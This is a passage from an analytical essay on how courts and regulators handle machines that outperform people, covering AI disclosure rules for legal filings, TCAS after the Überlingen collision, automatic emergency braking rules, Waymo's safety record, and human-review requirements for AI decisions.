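Some courts have added their own requirements, several of which the Civil Justice Council describes. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page. An order by a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania goes further, requiring filers to identify the AI-written passages, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that every citation has been verified under Rule 11. New South Wales requires the author of written submissions prepared with AI to confirm that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant.

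The last item in the Pennsylvania order repeats a duty that lawyers already have. It may help people who represent themselves, since they are less likely to know about Rule 11. The other items require people to know when they have used AI, which is becoming hard. In a case reported in November 2026, a senior English prosecutor cited a precedent to the High Court that did not exist. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the *Guardian* as understanding that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Someone who thinks they have only searched the internet would not fill in a form about generative AI.

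The Civil Justice Council gave similar reasons for leaving lawyers' arguments alone. Its working group expected AI to become so integrated into legal software that people would struggle to tell when they had used it. It also worried that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility away from the lawyer. The final report, published in October 2026, recommends no general duty on lawyers to declare that they used AI for pleadings or written arguments, or to name the tool, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Lawyers would stay responsible for accuracy under their existing obligations.

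The working group would treat evidence differently. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, and experts would have to disclose it if AI had done so in their reports. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the group's explanation that the rule depends on the result of using AI, whatever the tool. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation could count as influence.

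### If false citations disappeared

If AI tools stopped inventing cases and misdescribing real ones, the Texas disclosure would give a judge almost no useful information about whether to trust a brief, and the New South Wales confirmation would become a formality. Both rules address AI's current limits, so courts could then drop them without much loss.

The witness declaration would still matter. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays the case of a police officer who asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, to get the highest sentence. The objection was that the court wants the mother's own words, not that the statement contained invented facts, and a better writing tool would make the problem worse. With expert reports, some of the worry is about errors, but the other side would still need to know how an expert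 reached a conclusion in order to challenge it.

The duty not to mislead would survive too, because a lawyer can mislead a court with a genuine case, for example by leaving out a later decision that overruled it. But the amount of checking the duty requires would change. Lawyers already quote from published law reports without comparing them with the court's original document, because the reports have proved reliable, and they could come to treat a research tool the same way. English judges' guidance from October 2025 hints at a similar change when it says that courts may need to remind lawyers to verify AI research "until the legal profession becomes familiar with these new technologies". However, the need for reminders depends on lawyers' habits, and lawyers may learn to check AI research long before the tools are reliable enough to make checking unnecessary.

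The two kinds of error may also disappear at different times. Invented cases should disappear first, because a simple program can check whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading it, and a lawyer who stops reading because the citations are all genuine will miss the remaining errors.

Courts already accept less checking in document review. The Civil Justice Council notes that people have to test and validate the AI system but needn't take part in the final disclosure exercise. It knew of no English dispute over this that a judge had to resolve. One reason courts accept less checking is that reviewers working by hand miss many relevant documents, so a program that misses a quarter of them may still be an improvement. Lawyers seldom invent cases, though, so a tool that invents even one citation in a thousand could be worse than what it replaces.

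That comparison considers only the cases a lawyer cites, but she may also fail to find the decisive case. She can comply with all the verification rules by carefully checking a list that leaves it out. If AI research becomes clearly better than keyword searching at finding such cases, her client could argue that she was negligent not to use it, and it would be no defense that every case she cited was real.

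## When do regulators require a machine to do the job?

A court decides only after an accident whether someone should have used a machine, and its ruling covers one set of facts. A regulator can set a rule for everyone in advance, as governments eventually did with marine radar. It then has to specify how well the machine must perform and which to obey when the machine and a person disagree, as aviation regulators have had to do.

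### Altitude control

Airliners cruising between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet may pass 1,000 feet above or below each other. Controllers used to keep them 2,000 feet apart because altimeters are less accurate in thin air. Halving the gap raised the number of cruising levels from seven to thirteen, so more flights could use the altitudes where jets burn the least fuel.

The closer spacing is safe only if aircraft stay at their assigned altitudes. Section 91.180 of the US aviation rules, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Operations Within Airspace Designated as Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum Airspace*, therefore closes the band to aircraft that do not meet the standards in Appendix G. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), that appendix requires two independent systems to measure altitude and at least one automatic system to control it. The automatic system must hold the aircraft within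 65 feet of the chosen altitude in straight and level flight through calm air. CustomsMobile's copy had the same wording in August 2026. Two aircraft that each drifted 65 feet toward the other would still be 870 feet apart, leaving aside altimeter errors, which the appendix limits separately.

The regulator offered airlines a benefit that was safe only with the machine, so it did not have to show that pilots who flew by hand were careless. An operator without the equipment could still fly lower and burn more fuel. A road authority could do the same by reserving a lane with very short gaps between cars for automated vehicles.

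### TCAS and the collision at Überlingen

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the backup. The unit on board queries nearby aircraft by radio, and their transponders reply with their altitude. The unit uses the replies to calculate how soon each aircraft will be closest. It first announces "Traffic, traffic" so that the crew look out. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken order to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

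On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller handling them was working two stations alone while a colleague rested. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Its pilots obeyed within seven seconds, according to Learmount, and the plane's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) then ordered them to climb.

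In the cockpit transcript published with *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, one of the Tupolev's crew points out that the system says "climb". Another answers, ["He is guiding us down"]. They kept descending despite a second, more urgent order to climb. The Boeing's crew had immediately followed the system's order to descend. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

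The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the same source of instructions. The Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended if both had followed TCAS, or descended while the Boeing stayed level if both had followed the controller. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended.

The crews had no common rule for conflicts between TCAS and a controller. American regulations already required pilots to follow TCAS, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not cover such conflicts, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. He thinks it was unfair to blame the Russian pilots. He also describes a near miss in almost the same circumstances over Japan in January 2001, between two airliners carrying 677 people. The German investigators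 found that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the international rules differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003 to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

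TCAS got this priority despite being imperfect. At Überlingen it kept ordering the Boeing to descend while the Tupolev was descending too, and engineers later improved its ability to reverse an order in such cases. Having every crew follow the same rule mattered more than having a perfect rule. The machine was a good choice because it coordinated its orders to the two aircraft and updated them continuously, while the controller did not know what orders TCAS had given either crew. These reasons still hold as controllers or machines improve, so this is not a limit-based rule in the usual sense. It is also narrow, since it gives the machine priority on one kind of decision for less than a minute.

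### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and brakes if the driver does not, or brakes harder if the driver brakes too gently. In March 2016, twenty manufacturers with more than 99 percent of the American market promised to make a low-speed version standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. About 90 percent of light vehicles made in 2022 had one.

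The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new cars in the United States, still decided that it needed a rule, which Congress had ordered in 2021. The promise covered only speeds up to about 25 mph, and most deaths happen above that speed, according to the text of the 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. So the rule, known as FMVSS 127, was mainly meant to make an existing device work better.

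FMVSS 127 applies to new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarizes the test requirements. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 mph, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. Testing in the dark matters because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen then. The brakes must also engage automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. In the false-alarm tests, the car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars and must not brake sharply.

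By law, a federal vehicle standard must be practicable. To show that this one was, NHTSA relied on its own tests, in which many cars from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided the obstacle at speeds higher than its existing procedures used. It estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. The rule was based on what machines could be expected to do, since it did not require every car to pass in 2024.

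The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, thought the expectation was too high. It asked NHTSA to reconsider and then sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble reliably avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, so the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts it.

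Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. The group called the delay unnecessary and found it confounding that the same department was hurrying to approve driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The comparison is not quite fair, because a robotaxi carries far more expensive sensors than an ordinary car. But the department could be asked whether the technology is inadequate or manufacturers are unwilling to pay for it. A deadline set in advance pushes manufacturers to improve their systems, but less so if the regulator extends it whenever they fall behind.

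### Varela v. FCA

Before the rule existed, people hurt by cars without automatic braking had to rely on the courts. In 2015, a 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokee rear-ended Melissa Varela's stopped car in Arizona, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter, Vivian. Automatic braking was standard on two of the more expensive versions of that Jeep and optional on the version that hit Varela's car. Her lawyer said the system cost carmakers about $100 and that buyers could get it only in a package with items such as a moonroof and leather seats, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Jeep can be sued over girl’s death in north Phoenix*.

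Varela sued the manufacturer and others for negligence and defective design. The defendants, whom the court called Chrysler, argued that federal policy barred the claim. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law displaces, or pre-empts, conflicting state law, including the duties that state courts enforce in negligence cases. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, but courts also find pre-emption implied when federal law is meant to occupy a whole field, when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct a federal objective. Chrysler relied on the last of these. NHTSA had refused in 2017 to make automatic braking compulsory, and Chrysler said the agency had done so to leave manufacturers free to innovate.

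Chrysler had a strong precedent on its side. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the US Supreme Court barred a claim that a car should have had a driver's airbag. A federal standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, because the government thought a mixture would be safer. A jury verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that purpose.

In *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022), the Arizona Supreme Court reviewed the agency's documents and found no policy that carmakers should be free to leave out automatic braking. In 2017 NHTSA had said that voluntary efforts were working almost as well as a rule would, that a rule would take three years or more, and that the agency had more urgent work. The court described this as a view about "need and speed". If the agency had any aim, it was to get automatic braking into cars as soon as possible, and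 a verdict for Varela might help.

Two other US Supreme Court decisions fitted the facts better. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not prevent a lawsuit over a missing guard. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a standard let manufacturers choose between two kinds of rear seat belt, mainly because of cost, and that did not bar a claim that Mazda should have used the better one. The Arizona court also overruled a 2019 state appeals court decision that had barred a similar claim against Nissan.

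The ruling did not decide whether the Jeep was defective, so Varela still had to prove her case. Chrysler blamed an inattentive driver and pointed out that the car met every federal standard. But under the ruling, a jury can usually require a safety device when a regulator has been silent about it. This resembles Hand's answer to the tug owner who might have relied on the radio statute.

FMVSS 127 could complicate later cases. Under a federal statute, meeting a safety standard does not by itself protect a manufacturer from liability, so the new rule is normally a minimum. But a manufacturer sued over a 2028 model might argue that the agency chose the later deadline for safety reasons. NHTSA's 2026 announcement supports that argument more than its 2017 refusal did, because the announcement describes the extension as preventing a "premature rollout". The argument should work best against a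 claim that the car ought to have passed the 2024 tests early, and is much weaker against a claim like Varela's that the car had no automatic braking at all.

### Rules that assume a driver

Emergency braking assists a human driver. Much of the existing law doesn't fit cars without one, because it was written on the assumption that a human would be driving. According to its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA has examined 81 of its vehicle standards to see how they apply to automated vehicles and other unusual designs.

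For example, FMVSS 135, the standard for light-vehicle brakes, assumes that someone will press a brake pedal. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to apply the standard differently to vehicles without manual controls, and it later extended the comment period (NHTSA, 2026). Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes the proposal as ending the pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. NHTSA also proposed in 2026 to loosen the procedure for temporarily exempting vehicles from its standards.

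A pedal is useless in a car that nobody can drive, so regulators lose little by dropping the requirement there. But they can't delete every rule that assumes a human driver. Traffic law punishes drivers, so a police officer who stops an empty car has nobody to ticket. Under a California statute that took effect in July 2026, the officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. Someone would still need to be held responsible even if the cars drove perfectly, so California shifted the duty to the manufacturer.

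Britain has gone further. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorizes self-driving cars, and a company must take responsibility for how each authorized model drives. The person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Ministers must lay safety principles before Parliament that aim both to meet the "careful and competent" benchmark and to make roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The benchmark's wording resembles the British criminal test for careless driving, which compares a motorist with a competent and careful driver. In 2025 the government said it aimed to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

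United Nations rules, which many countries in Europe and elsewhere apply, use a similar standard. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, allows a car to keep itself in its lane on motorways without constant supervision, at first only up to 60 km/h and now up to 130. The system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation includes a model of a careful and competent driver to help decide which collisions a car could have prevented when another vehicle cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 19 meters. UN negotiators have also been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which they aimed to finish in 2026.

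The model driver gives engineers a definite standard to test against, but its reaction time is that of a human. A machine that started braking after 0.3 seconds would travel only 5 meters before braking. It could prevent some collisions that the model driver could not, but a designer who aimed only to match the model would have no reason to prevent them.

### Do driverless cars beat the benchmark?

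The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, an American driverless taxi company. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent below the 3.77 for human drivers, and puts its rate of crashes with a serious injury or death 95 percent below theirs.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers has to adjust for differences in reporting, because companies report every slight contact while people leave many crashes unreported. Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires, and human crashes from police records in the same areas. It raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also weights the human figures toward the parts of each city where its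 cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

The comparison also depends on where people drive. Waymo's rate was 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction was therefore 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles.

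Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, independently checked data from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicate reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. However, the institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless miles and NHTSA doesn't require them to. A regulator that wants to hold every company to a human benchmark will need that mileage data.

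Both studies compare the cars with all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, who are easier to beat than the careful and competent drivers of the British benchmark. To match Waymo, careful and competent drivers would need an injury-crash rate about 82 percent below the average. That seems unlikely, but nobody has measured it. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but no one knows how many miles such drivers cover. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so even the mileage in these studies is weaker evidence about them.

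The human benchmark excludes freeways. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but it suspended freeway rides in all its markets. In California this was the second halt of the year over highway safety problems, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the California order stays in force until the company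 corrects the problems.

Recalls point to the same kind of weakness. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026 it issued two more recalls on the same day, and one of the faults had no fix yet, according to Carscoops. A car can have an excellent injury record and still do things that few human drivers would do, such as entering a closed road. Such incidents may not show up in crash statistics until someone is hurt. The regulator in California acted on the behavior without waiting for an injury, and it restricted only the roads where the problem had appeared. A single average benchmark would not have given it a reason to do either.

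### When most cars beat the benchmark

Suppose a second company builds a system with 3 injury crashes per million miles, 20 percent fewer than the human figure of 3.77. The car would pass a test based on the average human driver. Over 100 million miles it would have 300 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars would have 67 at their present rate. Allowing the second car on the road prevents injuries when the only alternative is a human driver, but it adds injuries when passengers choose it over a car like Waymo's.

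The benchmark can also move as people stop driving. If insurers persuade the most dangerous drivers to switch first, the remaining drivers will be safer than today's, and the test will become harder for new automated cars. If careful commuters switch first because they are tired of traffic, the test will become easier. Neither change would reflect how safe a car ought to be. A fixed model driver, like the one in the UN regulation, avoids this drift but never gets stricter.

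British ministers could arguably refuse a mediocre model that would take passengers away from better ones, because the Act also aims to make roads safer than they would otherwise be. A standard that rose as the best machines improved would deal with the problem more directly, but manufacturers would find it harder to plan for.

In a lawsuit the human benchmark matters less. American courts usually judge design-defect claims by whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. An injured person can point to a rival's system, and the manufacturer can't defend itself just by showing that its car drives better than a person. The same reasoning may eventually affect cars that people drive. Marquette University Law School's *As We Approach our Autonomous Future* discusses whether much safer automated vehicles could lead juries to find conventional ones defective, and takes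 the appeal court's ruling in *Varela* to mean that they might. That goes well beyond *Varela*, where the manufacturer already sold the missing device on the same Jeep model.

### Could it become negligent to drive?

The Hand formula can be applied to a person who chooses to drive instead of taking a driverless taxi. If Waymo's figures are accurate, driving adds 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. If an injury crash costs other people $100,000 on average, the added expected loss on a ten-mile trip is about $3.10. If the taxi costs $10 more than driving, the driver is not negligent under the formula. The true loss from driving is probably smaller, because these crash rates include crashes that another driver caused.

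Ordinary driving is not yet negligent under the Hand formula. Driverless taxis don't serve most places, and Waymo's record comes from cities with little snow. The burden of giving up driving also includes losing the freedom to go where and when one likes, which Hand counted in the bargee's favor.

The result changes for unusually dangerous drivers. If exhaustion makes a driver ten times as risky as average, the expected loss on the same trip rises to more than $35, well above the $10 for a taxi. Courts already treat driving in that state as negligent. A cheap driverless ride makes it harder for him to claim he had no other way home, and it could extend the duty to people with milder impairments, such as poor night vision.

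A person whose own car can drive itself is in an even weaker position. If she switches the system off and then causes a crash it would have prevented, she is much like the officers of the *Thomas Barry*, who had a working radar and left it off. She can't defend herself by pointing to the cost of buying such a car, as people who don't own one can. Her best defense is that the system was bad at the kind of road she was on, as the California order shows it can be.

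### The reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the American law professor Ryan Abbott also arrives at liability for human drivers, but he starts with liability for the machine. When a computer does a job that a person used to do and causes an accident, the victim may be able to sue the manufacturer under product liability law, which can impose liability without fault. Abbott thinks this discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. If a manufacturer can show that its computer is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would judge the computer's conduct under negligence rules, as if a person had done the same thing.

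Abbott's second step is to judge everyone by what a reasonable computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use. Suppose a child runs into the road, and a sober, attentive driver can't stop in time, though a computer could have. The driver is not negligent under today's law, but he would be liable under Abbott's standard, even though he did his best. Abbott accepts this consequence. People could still drive, but they would pay for the accidents that a machine would have avoided, and rising insurance costs would encourage them to stop.

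One objection to Abbott's proposal is that it makes no sense to call someone careless for failing to do what no human can do. The law already ignores some personal limits, as when the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971). But a learner can reach that standard with practice, and no amount of practice gives a person a computer's reaction time. Justice Utter made a similar complaint about *Helling*, that judges who want liability without fault should say so. Abbott's proposal is easier to defend as liability without fault, a rule about who should pay for the added risk of human driving.

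It is also unclear which computer to use. Waymo's system and the imagined second company's would avoid different accidents, and both will change within months. A court would have to simulate the crash with a specific version of one system, which again raises the problem of proving what a machine would have done. Sensor recordings may make this easier in cases involving drivers than in those involving doctors, if the driver's car kept any.

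The objection to the first step is that a victim who has to prove negligence by a computer may need to explain a decision that even its developers can't explain. The manufacturer has the data and is best placed to prevent the next accident, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so even when its cars already drive better than people. Abbott's incentive argument is strongest if liability costs keep safer cars off the road. But if driverless cars crash as rarely as they do in Waymo's data, their manufacturers can probably afford to pay for the crashes that remain.

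Abbott's standard would also burden people who have no practical alternative. He makes practicality a condition, but a standard for everyone would have to distinguish a driver in central Phoenix, who can call a driverless taxi, from one in a snowy rural county, who can't. Courts can do that under the ordinary negligence standard by asking what alternatives the driver had before setting out.

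## What becomes of human review when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer?

Abbott would judge human drivers by what a machine could have done. Many AI laws instead let a machine do the work and require a person to check it. Once the machine is better than the person, whether that requirement still makes sense depends on what the person is there to do.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act's main requirement for human oversight concerns system design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must build high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of their own tendency to rely on it too much. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent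 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. These duties start in December 2027 for systems like those for hiring, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The stated aim of oversight is to reduce risk, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that a particular overseer does so.

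Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader. As reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exemption rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the decision.

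An organisation can't escape Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the machine produces. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's highest court went further in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, holding that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Lenders have good reason to rely more on a score as it becomes more accurate, so better scoring makes the prohibition more likely to apply.

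In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. Its later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that an early draft from the member states dropped the change. The European Parliament expects to settle its position on the wider reform in February 2027 (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Britain has already replaced Article 22 with four new articles (EduVerse, *Automated individual decision-making*).

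California's rule covers only whether a health plan must pay for a treatment as medically necessary. *California SB 1120* (AGORA, 2024) says software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. A licensed professional must decide after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The California Medical Association (2024), which sponsored the bill, pointed to reports that insurers' algorithms had wrongly denied necessary care. In one such report, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials. Doctors had signed those denials, which may be why the California law describes what the doctor must consider.

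Illinois mostly bans AI from therapy. *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. It can draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Companies can't sell AI therapy to the public, and each violation of the act can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

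In American medical device law, by contrast, the reviewer is a reason for lighter regulation. A 2016 federal statute exempts some software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation. Among other conditions, the clinician must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) previously insisted that exempt software give the doctor several options. Under guidance issued in January 2026, it won't enforce device requirements against software that recommends only one, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A doctor who sees one option instead of several has less to compare it with, so the exemption depends even more on how well she can check the reasoning.

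### When does a reviewer help?

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 benefit claims a year and gets 10 percent of them wrong. An official working alone would get 8 percent wrong. She reviews every decision, reversing 60 percent of the machine's wrong ones and 3 percent of its right ones. She corrects 600 of the 1,000 errors but reverses 270 of the 9,000 correct decisions. That leaves 670 errors, compared with 1,000 for the machine alone and 800 for the official alone.

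Now the agency buys a version that gets only 2 percent of cases wrong. If the official's habits don't change, she corrects 120 of the 200 errors and overturns 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions, leaving 374 errors. That is far fewer than the 800 she would make alone, but more than the 200 the machine would make without her.

The general condition is simple. Let *m* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct outputs that she spoils. The error rate after review is

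m(1 − c) + (1 − m)s,

which is lower than *m* only if

m > s ÷ (s + c).

For this official, the threshold is an error rate of 0.03 ÷ 0.63, or about 4.8 percent. Her review improves the results if the machine errs more often than that and worsens them if it errs less often.

A reviewer can therefore be less accurate than the machine and still be useful. If the machine got 6 percent of claims wrong, compared with the official's 8 percent, her review would still cut the errors from 600 to 522. Her usefulness depends on whether she can tell the machine's wrong answers from its right ones.

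The agency can also choose which files she reads. Suppose the better machine marks 1,100 claims as doubtful, and 100 of its 200 errors are among them. The error rate in that group is 9 percent, well above the threshold. If she reads only those files, she corrects 60 errors and adds 30, so the total falls from 200 to 170. A law that required her to review all 10,000 would produce 374 errors and cost much more, because she would read about nine times as many files.

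Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose an insurer's software proposes to deny 2,000 requests for treatment, 100 of them wrongly, and a doctor with the official's habits checks the denials. She reverses 60 of the wrong ones and 57 of the right ones, so the number of errors falls only from 100 to 97. But 60 patients get care they need, while the insurer pays for 57 treatments that weren't necessary. A legislature could reasonably want that exchange. This is a good argument for California's law, which restricts software from refusing care but doesn't stop it from helping a plan approve requests quickly.

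In the model, the reviewer's habits stay the same, but rare errors are harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for target objects in cluttered images, as baggage screeners do. They missed about 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one and about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If the official corrected 20 percent of the machine's errors instead of 60 percent, her threshold would rise from 4.8 percent to 13 percent. She may also reverse fewer correct decisions as she comes to trust the machine. In the extreme case, she reverses nothing and only signs the machine's decisions.

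### What experiments found

The largest survey of the evidence found a pattern much like the model's. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a modest margin of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was the stronger of the two, but the combination tended to gain when the person was stronger. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing among options, which is what most human-review laws concern, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed gains.

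Those systems are several generations old, and AI has since improved at most of the tasks tested, so a person probably lowers performance in more cases today. Results also varied widely around the average. Many of the experiments used members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, and professionals with good information about when a system fails might do better.

Doctors working with AI have not reliably outperformed AI alone. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use the chatbot GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who used only their normal resources scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. A second trial by Goh and colleagues in 2025 tested decisions about how to manage patients. Doctors with GPT-4 clearly did better than those without it, and about as well as the chatbot alone. So a person need not make the machine's results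 worse, but the doctors did not measurably improve on them in either trial.

Other experiments measured automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and told them that an AI system had suggested the categories. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose correctly about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in only 20 percent of cases and the most experienced in 46 percent. A law that relies on human reviewers to catch an AI's errors depends on how well they perform when the AI is wrong.

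Article 14 tries to deal with this by making overseers aware of the problem. A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues suggests that awareness isn't enough. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who saw chatbot advice with deliberate errors in some of the cases scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who saw advice without the errors. The trial had only 44 participants, so its estimate is rough, but it found lower scores even among doctors who should have been unusually well prepared.

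A human-review law may also tell a doctor to override the system whenever she disagrees, but the Brown University experiment with mock jurors suggests that malpractice law makes this risky.

### Screening without a second reader

Breast screening shows how people can redesign human review instead of just adding a machine to it. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that method or to one in which AI first scored each scan for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

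Screening found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, and 262 in the other group, or 5.0 per 1,000. The number of readings fell by 44 percent. False positives hardly changed.

As with fetal monitoring, finding more does not prove that patients benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, and which include cancers that screening missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12 percent reduction could be due to chance, but the trial set out to show only that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and an increase of more than 18 percent was unlikely given the data. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent,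 and correctly cleared the same share of women without cancer. The trial has not shown whether it reduces deaths.

At least one radiologist read every scan in the MASAI trial, so it did not test AI alone. It does show that a second radiologist, long a standard safeguard, was unnecessary for most women once software could sort the scans. If a law written in 2020 had required two human readers, hospitals could not have made that improvement.

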